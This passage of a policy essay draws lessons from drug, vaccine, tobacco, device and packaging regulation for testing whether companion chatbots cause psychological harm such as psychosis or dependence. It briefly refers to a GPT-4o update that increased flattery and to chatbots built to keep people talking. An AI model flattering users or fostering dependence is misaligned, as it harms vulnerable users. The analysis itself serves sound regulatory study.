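Vaccine makers have run trials large enough to detect rare harms. In 1998 US regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, a major cause of severe diarrhoea in infants. Studies before licensing had found no link with intussusception, a condition in which one part of the bowel slides into another. Monitoring after release found about one extra case for every 10,000 infants vaccinated, and the maker withdrew the vaccine in October 1999.

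Merck was already developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, and had to show that it did not carry the same risk. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008), most of whom worked for Merck, describe the trial in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*. About 70,000 infants at more than 500 sites in 11 countries received the vaccine or a placebo. Vaccine makers normally test a vaccine on 5,000 to 10,000 people before it is licensed.

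The condition was so rare that the researchers expected only eight cases among the first 60,000 infants during the weeks of closest observation. That was too few to rule out a small increase in risk, so they aimed to rule out a tenfold increase. An even split of the eight cases between vaccine and placebo would have been just enough to do this. The results from the first 60,000 infants did not meet the criterion, so the researchers enrolled about 10,000 more. The trial eventually found similar risks in the two groups.

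An independent board checked which group each case belonged to as soon as doctors confirmed it, and could recommend stopping the trial if too many cases were in the vaccine group. RotaShield's extra cases had mostly occurred within a week of a dose, so the board tracked cases in that week separately. In simulations, a vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk triggered a safety warning at least 85% of the time, while a harmless vaccine triggered one about 6% of the time.

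A chatbot trial of the same size would probably reveal less. Intussusception has a clear definition, and the researchers knew roughly when to look for it. Psychosis can develop gradually, and nobody knows whether the risky period with a chatbot is the first week or the sixth month. The stopping rule would be easier to apply to chatbots, because a developer could review serious cases as they arose and switch everyone back to the older version.

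Regulators still asked for studies of RotaTeq after release, partly because infants who receive a vaccine routinely may differ from those in trials. Heyse and colleagues reported in 2008 that the early data showed no link with intussusception. Later surveillance in several countries found an added risk of a few cases per 100,000 infants. At that rate, there would have been about one extra case among the 35,000 infants vaccinated in the trial.

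Pooling trials does not entirely solve the problem. *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants* combined 25 trials with 200,594 participants and found 20 definite cases within 31 days of vaccination, 11 in the vaccine groups and 9 in the placebo groups. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, developers of newer rotavirus vaccines have returned to trials of about 7,000 infants and rely on monitoring after release to detect the rare risk. The 70,000-infant trial is therefore a precedent for testing a specific, well-founded suspicion, but a weak one for requiring trials that large for every new product.

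### Choosing people at higher risk

Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's users are vulnerable, and that using it raises their risk of serious harm from 5% to 15%. The other 98% have a risk of 0.5% with or without the chatbot. Among all users, the risk rises from 0.59% to 0.79%. A trial that recruits from the general population needs about 26,900 people in each group to detect that change. A trial of vulnerable people alone needs about 140 in each group.

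The general sample would contain about 540 vulnerable people in each group, nearly four times as many as necessary. It has to be this large because the researchers don't know which people are vulnerable, so they must detect about 54 extra cases on top of the 159 that would have happened anyway. If they could identify the vulnerable people at the start and analyse them separately, a general sample of about 6,900 in each group would be enough.

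In this example, serious harm to one vulnerable user in ten, or 200,000 people among 100 million users, raises the overall rate by only 0.2 percentage points, which sounds tolerable.

Screening can be worthwhile even if it is inaccurate. If only half the people selected for the trial were vulnerable, it would need about 310 people in each group. If only one in ten were, it would need about 2,240, still far fewer than 26,900. The EAGLES trial of drugs for quitting smoking likewise enrolled people with psychiatric histories as a separate group.

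Screening by psychiatric history alone could miss many of the people it is most important to include. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports that at one large medical centre 61% of cases described as AI psychosis involved people having their first psychotic episode, who had no earlier episode to report. A single centre's figure may not be typical, but it is a reason not to rely on diagnosis alone. Researchers could also ask about family history of psychosis, unusual beliefs and recent sleep loss, and accept that many of the people they select will not be vulnerable.

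Drug developers often do the reverse and exclude complicated patients. FDA's *Enhancing Participation in Clinical Trials* (2025), which is nonbinding guidance, encourages them to recruit people who resemble the drug's likely users, including those with disabilities or several illnesses. According to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues New Guidance for Enhancing Participation in Drug Clinical Trials* (2025), the agency advises against automatically excluding higher-risk patients. It suggests that a trial can begin with lower-risk people and admit others once early results look acceptable. That sequence would suit a chatbot trial, provided the developer reached the later stage before release. Whether to expose vulnerable people to a suspected risk at all depends partly on consent.

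A trial of vulnerable people alone covers only the vulnerabilities that researchers thought of. Testing many groups separately makes false alarms more likely. With ten separate groups and a 5% threshold for each, a harmless product would have a 40% chance of triggering at least one. King & Spalding complain that the FDA's guidance does not explain how to tell a real difference between subgroups from chance. The standard remedy is to name the groups in advance and use a stricter threshold, which for ten groups requires about 70% more people in each. A regulator could reasonably choose two or three groups based on existing evidence and treat differences in any others as reasons for further study.

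### Children of different ages

California's SB 1119 covers everyone under 18, but no single trial could represent them all. A six-year-old may believe that a talking toy is alive, while a 16-year-old may know what a chatbot is and still rely on it after a break-up. Young children also cannot reliably complete a depression questionnaire, so researchers would have to ask parents or teachers. To detect a shift of 0.1 standard deviations separately in four age bands, a trial would need about 6,300 children in each arm, or 12,600 altogether. Rules for child-resistant packaging already specify the ages of the children on their test panels.

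US drug law has a longer record of requiring studies on children. Under the Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 (PREA), the FDA can require them when a company seeks approval for a new active ingredient, use, dosage form, dosing regimen or route of administration. Drugs for rare diseases are largely exempt. These triggers are much more precise than "substantial modification", and they cover changes to existing products. *The Dark Side of PREA* (Karst, 2026) reports that 541 products have been assessed under the law since 2012.

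Companies often finish required pediatric studies late. McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, followed 338 studies that the FDA had required for new drugs approved from 2011 to 2023, all due after approval. Of the 222 due by the end of 2024, companies completed 24.3% by the original deadline. Ten years after approval, 59.5% of studies were complete, when 92% should have been. Labels took an average of 5.7 years to change when a study supported use in children, and 8.3 years when it showed a lack of safety or benefit.

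The drug studies were least likely to include the youngest children. About 79% included adolescents, half included children aged two to five, and 18% included newborns. Some of this difference is reasonable because newborns do not get every disease. Public records contain little information about why studies ran late, but a chatbot law that let developers release a product to children before studying its effects on them could lead to similar delays. The drug studies were planned to last 5.6 years on average, and a chatbot developer might replace its model a dozen times in that period.

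Congress strengthened the penalties in February 2026. Before then, the FDA could publish a letter naming a company that missed its deadline, and could ask a court to seize the drug or stop its sale. It can now also pursue fines and criminal penalties if the company did not exercise due diligence. But it cannot withdraw a drug's approval merely because the company failed to do the study. The late studies that McGonigle and colleagues counted all predate the change, so it is too early to know whether the new penalties will help.

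Karst objects that the cost of the studies can make a profitable drug worthless, and proposes a way to avoid them. Generic drugs are exempt, so a company might win approval for a generic copy of its own drug and then give up the original approval, along with the duty to study children. Karst knows of no such copy that the FDA has approved. A chatbot law would need to close the equivalent loophole, in which a developer moves an untested model into a product the duty does not cover.

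The FDA's guidance discourages companies from testing older children first and younger ones later without a scientific reason. For a medicine, that order can leave sick toddlers waiting years for a treatment. Few young children urgently need an AI companion, so a regulator could more easily justify starting with teenagers, as long as younger children couldn't use the product in the meantime.

### Heavy users, languages and cultures

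If 1% of users talk to a chatbot for more than three hours a day, a random sample of 1,000 people will include about ten of them, too few to draw conclusions about the users who worry clinicians most. A developer can instead find people who already use the chatbot this much and randomly assign them to the old or new version, since researchers could hardly instruct randomly chosen people to spend three hours a day with it. This would show whether the update made things worse for heavy users, but not whether the chatbot made them heavy users in the first place.

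How the developer invites people affects who joins. If it invites whoever is using the app at a random moment, someone who uses it for three hours a day is 36 times as likely to be invited as someone who uses it for five minutes. That would be a convenient way to find heavy users, but any average would be misleading unless the researchers corrected for their overrepresentation.

Choosing which languages to test involves a similar trade-off between breadth and precision. The experiments on flattery described earlier recruited Americans, and the one on warmth recruited British adults. A model may handle a crisis well in English and badly in a language for which it had less training text. Questionnaires may also work less well in some cultures, because people there are more likely to report headaches and tiredness than sadness. A trial that could detect a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in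 each of 20 languages would need nearly 63,000 people. It would be more practical to run simulated users in every language, then hold human trials in the languages where the simulations went worst or the product had the most users.

### Volunteers and dropouts

People who join a trial differ from those who do not. They have time to answer questionnaires, and they trust the organiser enough to share their data. Someone who believes that a company is holding a conscious chatbot prisoner is unlikely to join that company's trial. A trial could therefore match the user base on age and sex and still include hardly anyone with the problem it was meant to detect.

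Developers can reduce this bias by inviting users at random and comparing those who accept with those who refuse, for instance on hours of use or activity at night. If heavy users make up 10% of the public but only 2% of the sample, researchers can count each one five times. The result then depends on a few people, and weighting cannot help if nobody from a group took part.

A 2022 US law on representative drug trials requires companies to submit diversity action plans for late-stage trials, but it has yet to take effect in practice. According to the law firm Reed Smith, a plan must set enrolment goals by race, ethnicity, sex and age group, justify them and explain how the company will meet them. Clinical Trials Arena reports that the requirement applies only to trials that begin enrolling at least 180 days after the FDA publishes its final guidance. That guidance was due by June 2025 but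 had not appeared as of July 2026, according to AJMC's *Why Cutting Trial Red Tape Won't Fix Clinical Trial Design* (2026).

The FDA took the draft guidance off its website in January 2025, after President Trump signed an executive order against diversity programmes. AJMC reports that the page returned with a disclaimer after a court order, but Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues write in *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (2026) that the agency had not restored the draft. In May 2026 a committee of the Republican-led House told the FDA in a report to keep implementing the requirement, but such reports do not have the force of law.

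Even if the plans took effect, they would only partly suit a chatbot trial. Race, ethnicity, sex and age can all affect how people respond to a product, but recruiting by these traits would not ensure that a trial included lonely users who have stopped sleeping. A version for digital products would also need enrolment goals for heavy use and mental health.

Recruiting more people can make up for the numbers lost to dropout. If a trial needs 33,600 people in each group and a fifth are expected to leave, researchers can recruit 42,000 per group. But a larger sample doesn't correct the bias that arises if people who are harmed are more likely to leave. In the trial designed to detect a doubling from 0.07%, researchers would expect about 24 cases in the comparison group and 47 among users of the new version. If 23 of those 47 people stopped answering, the two groups would show the same number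 of cases, so losing less than 0.1% of one group could hide the entire effect.

The rotavirus researchers came close to this standard, losing fewer than 0.1% of the infants to safety follow-up. They telephoned or visited families 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose, and sent registered letters to those they could not reach. They also kept checking on children who did not complete the trial as planned. *Robustness of the healthcare utilization results* records that 8,773 infants did not receive all three doses. To do the same for people who delete a chatbot app, a developer would have to collect each participant's telephone number, and perhaps a relative's, before they started using it.

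## Approval on evidence: medicines, medical devices and tobacco

Merck followed 70,000 infants because it could not sell its rotavirus vaccine in the United States until the FDA had accepted the evidence. US law requires this pre-market approval for medicines, the riskier medical devices and new tobacco products, but sets a different standard for each.

### How a medicine gets approved

Before a company tries a new drug on people, it must send the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. In phase 1, researchers typically give the drug to 20 to 100 people, often healthy ones, to learn what doses they can tolerate. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it, and researchers look for signs that it works and choose a dose. Phase 3 trials usually enrol hundreds or thousands of patients and compare the drug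 with a placebo or an existing treatment.

Since 1938, a company has had to show the FDA that a new drug is safe, and since 1962 it has also needed "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The agency weighs each drug's risks against its benefits, so it sets no general limit on side effects. It may approve a drug that extends the lives of people with cancer despite severe side effects, but it would reject a sleeping pill with the same side effects. The FDA can attach conditions to approval, such as further studies or restrictions on who may supply the drug. Since 2007 it has also been able to order new safety studies and label changes after approval.

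A regulator would find it awkward to weigh the benefits of a companion chatbot, because its maker usually promises no health benefit. If the maker claimed that the chatbot relieved loneliness, the regulator could ask for proof, which might be hard to supply. The four-week British trial by Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. If the only benefit is that people enjoy the product, the regulator must decide how much psychiatric risk enjoyment can justify, and drug law offers little guidance on that.

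Drug trials also depend on a fixed product, a known dose and a defined patient. A pharmacy tablet has the same ingredients as the one tested, and its label gives the dose and the illness it treats. A chatbot may change every few months, an hour with it can be spent on homework or on an argument about suicide, and anyone can use it. Some of the method would still transfer. Kirk and colleagues compared five levels of warmth, much as a phase 2 trial compares doses to find the right one, and a developer could run a similar comparison before choosing a chatbot's personality.

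### Antidepressants in young people

The FDA's best-known warning about a psychological side effect concerned drugs it had already approved. In 2004 it pooled 24 short trials of antidepressants in children and adolescents, with more than 4,400 participants. About 4% of those taking an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on a placebo, according to Pies (2026), in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* None of the participants died by suicide. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* gives the relative risk as 1.95, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.28 to 2.98, so the true risk could have been about 1.3 to 3 times that on a placebo.

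Almost none of the trials could have detected this increase alone. By the formula in the previous section, detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 people in each group, and these trials averaged fewer than 200 people per trial, across all groups. Pooling them was difficult because the companies had described similar events in different ways. The FDA had suicide experts, assembled by Columbia University, reclassify the events without knowing who had taken the drug. A chatbot regulator could avoid that work by making every developer use the same few endpoints from the start. Pooling several trials might then reveal a rare harm that each was too small to detect.

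The FDA's outside advisers voted 15 to 8 for a boxed warning, the agency's most prominent kind, and the FDA announced it in October 2004. In 2007 it extended the warning to adults under 25. People have argued about the warning's consequences ever since.

*Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024), a systematic review by Stephen Soumerai and colleagues, found 34 studies of the warnings' effects, 11 of which met its standards for research design. The reviewers concluded that after the warnings, young people received less mental health care, and suicide deaths and poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the reviewers found only one study that examined whether doctors monitored young patients more closely, as the FDA had wanted.

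Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry defend the warning in *Duty to Warn* (2020), arguing that the trials did find an increased risk and criticising the studies that attribute more suicides to the warning. Much of the disagreement is about studies that compare national trends in prescriptions and suicides. Such trends can move together for many reasons, and they do not show whether the young people who died had gone without treatment. The stricter studies in Soumerai's review handle these problems better, but they also lack a randomised comparison, because the warning reached the whole country at once.

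Pies objects that "suicidality" combines mild thoughts with dangerous attempts, although thoughts predict attempts poorly. Most company trials also exclude people who are actively suicidal, so their participants are at lower risk than many real patients. A chatbot trial would have both problems. A developer could report a small rise in "suicidality" without showing whether passing thoughts or attempts had increased, so a law should require separate figures for each.

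The American warning was still in force in 2024, according to The Hospitalist. In October 2026 Britain's medicines regulator announced a new boxed warning for antidepressant leaflets, directing patients to information about suicidal thoughts and behaviour. It said the aim was to make existing warnings clearer, and that the benefits outweigh the risks for the vast majority of people who take the drugs appropriately (MHRA, 2026).

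Whoever is right about the American antidepressant warning, the dispute is a reason to study the effects of a chatbot rule as well as the effects of chatbots. A warning could discourage people from using a chatbot that helps them, and a delayed release could keep it from them. If a regulator introduced a new warning in some randomly chosen regions first, it would get better evidence of the warning's effects than the national trends that people have argued over for 20 years in the antidepressant case.

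### Rimonabant

Rimonabant was a weight-loss drug that blocked the brain receptor that cannabis activates. European regulators approved it in 2006. In trials submitted to the FDA, about 26% of people on the full dose reported psychiatric symptoms such as anxiety or depression, compared with 14% on a placebo. In June 2007 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 0 against approval. The maker, Sanofi-Aventis, withdrew its application before the FDA decided, and the drug never went on sale in the United States.

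European regulators at first tried to keep rimonabant on sale, telling doctors in 2007 not to prescribe it to people who had major depression or were taking antidepressants. In October 2008 they concluded that the drug roughly doubled the risk of psychiatric disorders and that further restrictions would not solve the problem. They recommended suspending sales, and the maker stopped selling it. As a result, a trial of nearly 19,000 people, meant to find out whether the drug prevented heart attacks and strokes, ended early. Four people taking rimonabant and one taking the placebo had died by suicide. These deaths were too few to prove much by themselves, but they were consistent with the rest of the evidence.

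Rimonabant is a clear case of an approval process keeping a psychologically harmful product from the public in one place while people elsewhere used it for two years. It was also an easier case than most chatbots would be. The psychiatric symptoms were common enough to appear in trials of ordinary size, and researchers could compare their rate with the rate on placebo. European doctors could at least ask about depression before prescribing the drug. Chatbot users have no doctor to screen them, so telling people with a history of psychosis not to use one would probably be less effective than the instructions for rimonabant were.

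### EAGLES: a trial of psychiatric harm

Varenicline, sold as Chantix, helps people stop smoking. After it went on sale in 2006, the FDA received reports of patients who had become depressed, hostile or suicidal. The reports were hard to interpret because giving up smoking can itself disturb mood. In 2009 the agency put a boxed warning on varenicline and on bupropion, an antidepressant that doctors also prescribe for quitting, and ordered the two manufacturers to run a large trial. The European Medicines Agency also requested the trial, according to *Efficacy and safety of pharmacotherapies for smoking cessation in anxiety disorders*.

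*Neuropsychiatric safety and efficacy of varenicline, bupropion, and nicotine patch in smokers* (Anthenelli, Benowitz and colleagues, 2016) reports the results of a trial known as EAGLES. The researchers enrolled 8,144 smokers at 140 centres in 16 countries. About half had a past or present psychiatric disorder, most often depression or bipolar disorder. The researchers randomly assigned people within each half to varenicline, bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo for 12 weeks, then followed them for another 12. Everyone took two kinds of pill and wore a patch. At least two of these three were dummies, so neither the participants nor the staff knew who was getting which treatment.

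At every visit, a trained interviewer asked 25 questions about psychiatric symptoms. Patients met the composite endpoint if they had a sufficiently severe event in any of 16 categories, which were based on what patients had reported since the drugs went on sale. Anxiety, depression, hostility and "feeling abnormal" counted only if severe, because the researchers expected milder forms to be common. The other 12 categories, which included agitation, panic, psychosis and suicidal thoughts, counted if moderate or severe.

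| Treatment | No psychiatric disorder | Psychiatric disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Varenicline | 1.3% | 6.5% |
| Bupropion | 2.2% | 6.7% |
| Nicotine patch | 2.5% | 5.2% |
| Placebo | 2.4% | 4.9% |

Among people with no psychiatric disorder, varenicline looked slightly safer than the placebo. Among those with one, 16 more people per 1,000 had serious symptoms on varenicline than on the placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 fewer to 36 more. Anthenelli and colleagues reported no significant increase, but they acknowledged that the evidence was less clear for this group. They had chosen the trial's size to estimate an increase to within about 16 people per 1,000, but they set no limit on an acceptable increase and left that decision to others.

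The answer also depended on which psychiatric events were counted. FDA (2016) used its own, broader definition and found events in 12.2% of people with psychiatric disorders who took varenicline, against 9.5% on placebo. By a simple calculation, that difference is almost exactly at the usual threshold for statistical significance. *Antidepressants for smoking cessation*, a review that took more than 95% of its psychiatric data from EAGLES, counted events of any severity and concluded that bupropion did increase them. If a developer could choose its own composite outcome after seeing the data, it could probably find one that made its chatbot look harmless.

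The FDA's advisers disagreed too. The Hospitalist reported that of the 19 who voted, 10 wanted to remove the boxed warning, 4 to change it and 5 to keep it. *US drops bold warning from anti-smoking pills Chantix, Zyban* (Perrone, 2016) reports that the FDA removed it in December 2016, after European regulators had dropped theirs. Smoking kills a great many people, and the size of the drug's benefit must have made the decision easier. Among people with psychiatric disorders, 29% of those who took varenicline had stopped smoking in the last four weeks of treatment, against 11% of those on placebo.

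EAGLES is probably the best model for a large trial of psychological harm from a chatbot. A developer could copy its separate group of people with psychiatric histories, its regular interviews and its endpoint based on real complaints. But the trial left out the people at greatest risk. People with psychiatric disorders had to have been stable for six months, and the researchers excluded anyone they considered at high risk of suicide or self-harm. About 23% of participants did not complete the study, which is enough to hide a rare harm.

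A chatbot trial would also have no placebo, because people know when they are talking to a chatbot, although researchers could conceal which of two versions they had. The varenicline trial's timetable would be far too slow for most software. The FDA ordered the trial in 2009, the first participants joined in 2011, and the FDA removed the warning in 2016. The results were still useful by then because the drug had not changed, as most software would have.

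### Checks for suicidal thoughts and for abuse

After the antidepressant dispute, the FDA began to recommend that companies check for suicidal thoughts systematically instead of waiting for patients to mention them. Its 2012 draft guidance covers psychiatric drugs and several other kinds of drug that act on the brain. Researchers ask every participant about suicidal thoughts and behaviour at the start and at each planned visit, often using the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS). A single trial need not be large enough to show whether the drug raises the risk of either, because the FDA can combine its data with those from similar trials.

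The agency had already found a similar risk with epilepsy drugs, some of which doctors also prescribe for bipolar disorder, when it pooled the results of 199 earlier trials in 2008. About 0.4% of treated patients had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, roughly twice the rate on placebo. A chatbot developer could add a C-SSRS interview to any trial at little cost, even one of a language tutor. The developer would need clinicians on call for participants who said they were in danger.

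Companies must also test whether people are likely to misuse certain drugs that affect the brain. In the usual study, researchers recruit a few dozen people who already take similar drugs recreationally. Each person takes the new drug, a placebo and a known drug of abuse on separate days, without knowing which is which. They rate how much they like each drug's effect from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral, and say whether they would take it again. If they like the new drug much more than the placebo, the government may restrict how doctors prescribe it.

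In these studies, liking a drug counts as evidence of danger, whereas in the A/B test of GPT-4o, users' liking for the model counted in favour of release. Both interpretations can be right, because people may like a drug because it cures them, as with penicillin, or for other reasons, as with heroin. Drug studies use a known drug of abuse as a comparison, and a chatbot test could similarly compare a new companion with a version deliberately built to keep people talking. The test would need to last longer than a drug study, because Kirk and colleagues found that people's wish to continue and their enjoyment diverged over four weeks. Recruiting people who already use chatbots compulsively raises an ethical difficulty, though drug researchers face much the same one.

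### Tobacco: counting people who might start

Under a 2009 law, the maker of a new tobacco product must show the FDA that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". This standard takes the place of a safety requirement, which cigarettes could hardly meet. The agency considers the whole population, including people who do not use tobacco. It must take into account whether current users would become more or less likely to stop and non-users more or less likely to start.

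Suppose a new e-cigarette leads 10,000 smokers to switch, and each of them avoids ten units of harm. It also attracts teenagers who would never have smoked, and each of them suffers two units of harm. The product does more harm than good if it attracts more than 50,000 teenagers. A trial on smokers would give the same favourable result however many teenagers the product attracted, because everyone in the trial already uses nicotine.

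Companion chatbots raise the same problem. A trial might show that a companion comforts isolated adults but miss a larger effect on teenagers who had friends and now see less of them. None of the chatbot trials described earlier measured who would take up a companion because it was on sale. To estimate that, a developer would have to show the product and its advertising to people who do not use companions, ask whether they intend to use it, and check after release who signed up. The tobacco test seems to me the most useful part of these three regimes for a product that spreads socially. Its weakness is that a regulator must compare quite different harms and benefits. Decades of data on disease make this possible for smoking, but nobody has comparable data for chatbots.

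In its application, a company must report what it knows about the product's health risks and how they compare with those of other tobacco products. It must also describe the ingredients and manufacturing, and include samples and proposed labels. The law refers to well-controlled investigations, which may include trials on people, but it lets the FDA accept other valid scientific evidence. Companies therefore submit laboratory measurements, surveys of likely users and studies of how people use the product.

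The volume of applications nearly overwhelmed the system. The FDA extended the rules to e-cigarettes in 2016, when millions of people already used them, and let existing products stay on sale while it postponed the deadline for applications. After paediatricians and health groups sued, a federal court forced it to bring the deadline forward. By the new deadline, in September 2020, companies had applied for about 6.7 million products, largely because each combination of flavour, strength and size counted as a separate product. The law gives the agency 180 days to review an application. By mid-2025 it had authorised 39 e-cigarette products, and shops were selling many unauthorised ones.

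A chatbot law could produce a similar backlog of applications. Some companion sites let users create their own characters, and if each counted as a product, one company might need millions of approvals. A regulator would do better to approve the underlying model together with the limits on what users can build. It would also have to decide what happens to chatbots already in use. If they may stay on the market while applications are pending, as e-cigarettes did, a long queue benefits the companies that released their products first.

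### *FDA v. Wages and White Lion*

The tobacco law leaves open what evidence is enough, and two small makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids sued the FDA over what it required. The agency had rejected their applications in 2021 because they lacked strong evidence that sweet and fruity flavours helped adult smokers more than tobacco flavour did. Such evidence could have come from, for example, a randomised trial or a study following users over time. The companies argued that the FDA had earlier told applicants they probably would not need long-term studies. A federal appeals court agreed that the agency had changed the requirements after the companies applied.

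In April 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed with the appeals court. An agency may change its position if it acknowledges the change, gives good reasons and considers how far people had relied on the old one. The Court found the FDA's demands consistent enough with its earlier guidance, in which the agency had never promised to accept weaker evidence. But the FDA had said that companies' plans to keep their products away from children were critical and then did not read them, so the Court told the lower court to reconsider whether that error affected the outcome.

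The decision mostly favours a chatbot regulator. The science is young, and a benchmark that seems adequate this year may prove inadequate next year, so the regulator needs to be able to ask for better evidence. But a start-up that spends its money on one kind of study and then learns that it needed another may go out of business. As a fair compromise, the regulator could publish its endpoints and minimum sample sizes and apply them to any trial that begins within, say, the next 12 months.

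### Why most chatbots escape device review

The FDA already reviews some software as a medical device, and in principle it could review a chatbot. The law covers products intended to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease or other condition. The agency judges intention mainly by the maker's labels, advertisements and other statements. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression is therefore a device, but the same model generally isn't one if it is sold as "someone to talk to", even if many of its users are depressed. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle without claiming to treat an illness is also exempt, so makers can say quite a lot about stress and well-being without making their product a device.

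For drugs and devices, this rule sensibly keeps the FDA from having to approve ordinary products such as walking shoes, even though walking may help with depression. For chatbots, however, it gives companies a reason not to say that their products are meant to help. A company that tries to help depressed people and says so may have to run a clinical trial, while one that attracts the same people and adds a disclaimer may not have to test anything. Bernstein's proposal to regulate products by their effects would remove that advantage, but it would also cover many products that were never meant as medicine.

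Becker's Behavioral Health's *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use* notes that the FDA does not regulate most AI tools for mental health. Moen (2026), writing for the maker of a wellness app in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, checked the FDA's list of 1,614 authorised AI devices in September 2026 and found no generative AI product for a mental health condition. MedTech Dive reported around the same time that no medical device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way".

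Software that does count as a device does not always need a trial. The lowest-risk devices usually need no review. Makers of most moderate-risk devices must show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and only the riskiest devices face something close to drug approval. Equivalence would be a poor test for companions, as would comparison with a rival, because if the first one fosters dependence, all its successors may too.

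Device law handles frequent updates well. Since 2022 a maker has been able to submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results it will accept. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new application. For a chatbot, the plan could set limits on flattery and on encouragement of dependence that every retrained version must meet. But the plan would have stopped the GPT-4o update only if it had covered flattery.

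### After the November 2025 meeting

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee how to regulate generative AI devices for mental health. The chair opened by saying that the meeting would not focus on broadly available tools, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The committee instead discussed an imaginary chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy.

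FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that members wanted trials done before such a device went on sale to include participants who resemble real patients, and to analyze harms and cases the chatbot missed. They doubted that people on a waiting list made a good comparison group. They wanted monitoring after release to collect the same kinds of evidence. For children, they wanted large, well-controlled trials run by specialists, and a device designed for each age group.

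The FDA then asked about progressively harder cases, first selling the chatbot without a prescription, then letting it diagnose depression, and finally using it to treat someone who had been feeling sad but had no diagnosis and had not seen a doctor. Almost anyone who has confided in ChatGPT after a bad week could fit that last description. For that case, members wanted high-quality trials by independent investigators over a substantial period, and they named unhealthy attachment to the chatbot as one of the risks. Current law requires no such trials if the maker avoids calling the chatbot a treatment.

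The agency has not turned this advice into rules. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in general, asking for comments on how to judge risk, evaluate products before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not propose a change of policy. The paper contains 26 questions, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026).

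One idea in the FDA's discussion paper is to assess a device's competence with benchmarks and then confirm the results clinically (AuntMinnie, *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*). This would suit chatbots well, because the benchmarks could cover far more situations than a trial, and the trial could check whether good scores translated into good results for patients. Developers of general models could also file information about them with the FDA for device makers to use. The makers would still have to prove that their own devices were safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

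The paper also suggests sorting devices by how independently they act and how serious an incorrect output would be. These criteria suit diagnostic tools but miss much of the danger of companion chatbots, which can make someone dependent without ever giving an incorrect answer. A third scale, for the effects of months of heavy use, would cover more of that danger.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but wants the FDA to exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. By November the agency had more than 500 comments, many of them contradictory, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Even if the FDA adopted the strictest of them, it probably could not regulate a companion chatbot whose maker claims no medical purpose unless Congress changed the definition of a device.

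## Tests on panels of ordinary people: packaging, labels, car screens and flashing images

Drug companies cannot be sure in advance what evidence will satisfy the FDA. A fixed performance test is more predictable because the regulator publishes a procedure and a pass mark, and any product that reaches the mark passes. Some of these tests measure how ordinary people react to a product. One of the oldest checks whether small children can open pill bottles.

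### Child-resistant packaging

Under the Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can require packaging that most children under five cannot open quickly. Its rules cover most prescription pills, as well as aspirin, turpentine and many other household products. The commission cannot require a particular design, so makers can use any cap that passes the test in CPSC's *Poison Prevention Packaging* (2023).

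A tester sits with two children aged between 42 and 51 months, often at their nursery school, and asks them to open identical packages. The children may talk, copy each other and bang the packages on the floor. After five minutes the tester opens another package in front of them at normal speed, without explaining how. If the children have not yet tried using their teeth, the tester mentions that they can. They then get another five minutes, and before they leave the tester warns them never to open such packages when they are alone.

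To pass, a package must keep out at least 85% of the children for the first five minutes and at least 80% for the full ten. The test starts with 50 children. The package passes if no more than three open it before the demonstration and no more than five do so over the whole ten minutes. It fails if 11 or more open it before the demonstration or 15 or more do so overall. Any result in between requires testing another 50 children, up to a total of 200. At 200, the package passes if no more than 30 children have opened it before the demonstration and no more than 40 have done so overall.

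This pass mark allows up to one child in five to open the package. It also does not adjust for sampling error. A package passes if exactly 40 of 200 children open it, although the true share could be as high as about 26%.

The package is also tested on a separate panel of 100 adults aged 50 to 70. Each has five minutes to open and close one package using only the printed instructions, then one minute to open and close another. At least 90% must succeed. CPSC's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) introduced this panel to replace one of adults aged 18 to 45. The commission had written the original test before child-resistant packaging was common, as CPSC (1994) acknowledged, and so had no experience of how people used it. According to the trade magazine Packaging World, the commission admitted that testing older adults would remove the designs that older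 people found hardest to open. This also protects children, because a grandparent who finds a cap too hard to use may leave it off.

Makers must send the commission a sample of each type of package, but the regulations only recommend sending their test results. This is self-certification, which is much cheaper for a regulator than approving every bottle.

### Whether the packaging saved lives

In 1972, 216 American children under five died from poisoning by the kinds of product the rules now cover. The average for 2016 to 2018 was about 24 a year, according to CPSC's *Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities from 1972 2018*. Packaging does not explain the whole decline, because medical care improved over the same period and fatal accidents of every kind became rarer among children. CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* summarises another staff study, which adjusted for the general fall in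 accidental deaths and for changes in how much of each medicine people took. Even with these adjustments, the study estimated that child-resistant packaging for aspirin and oral prescription drugs had saved about 700 children.

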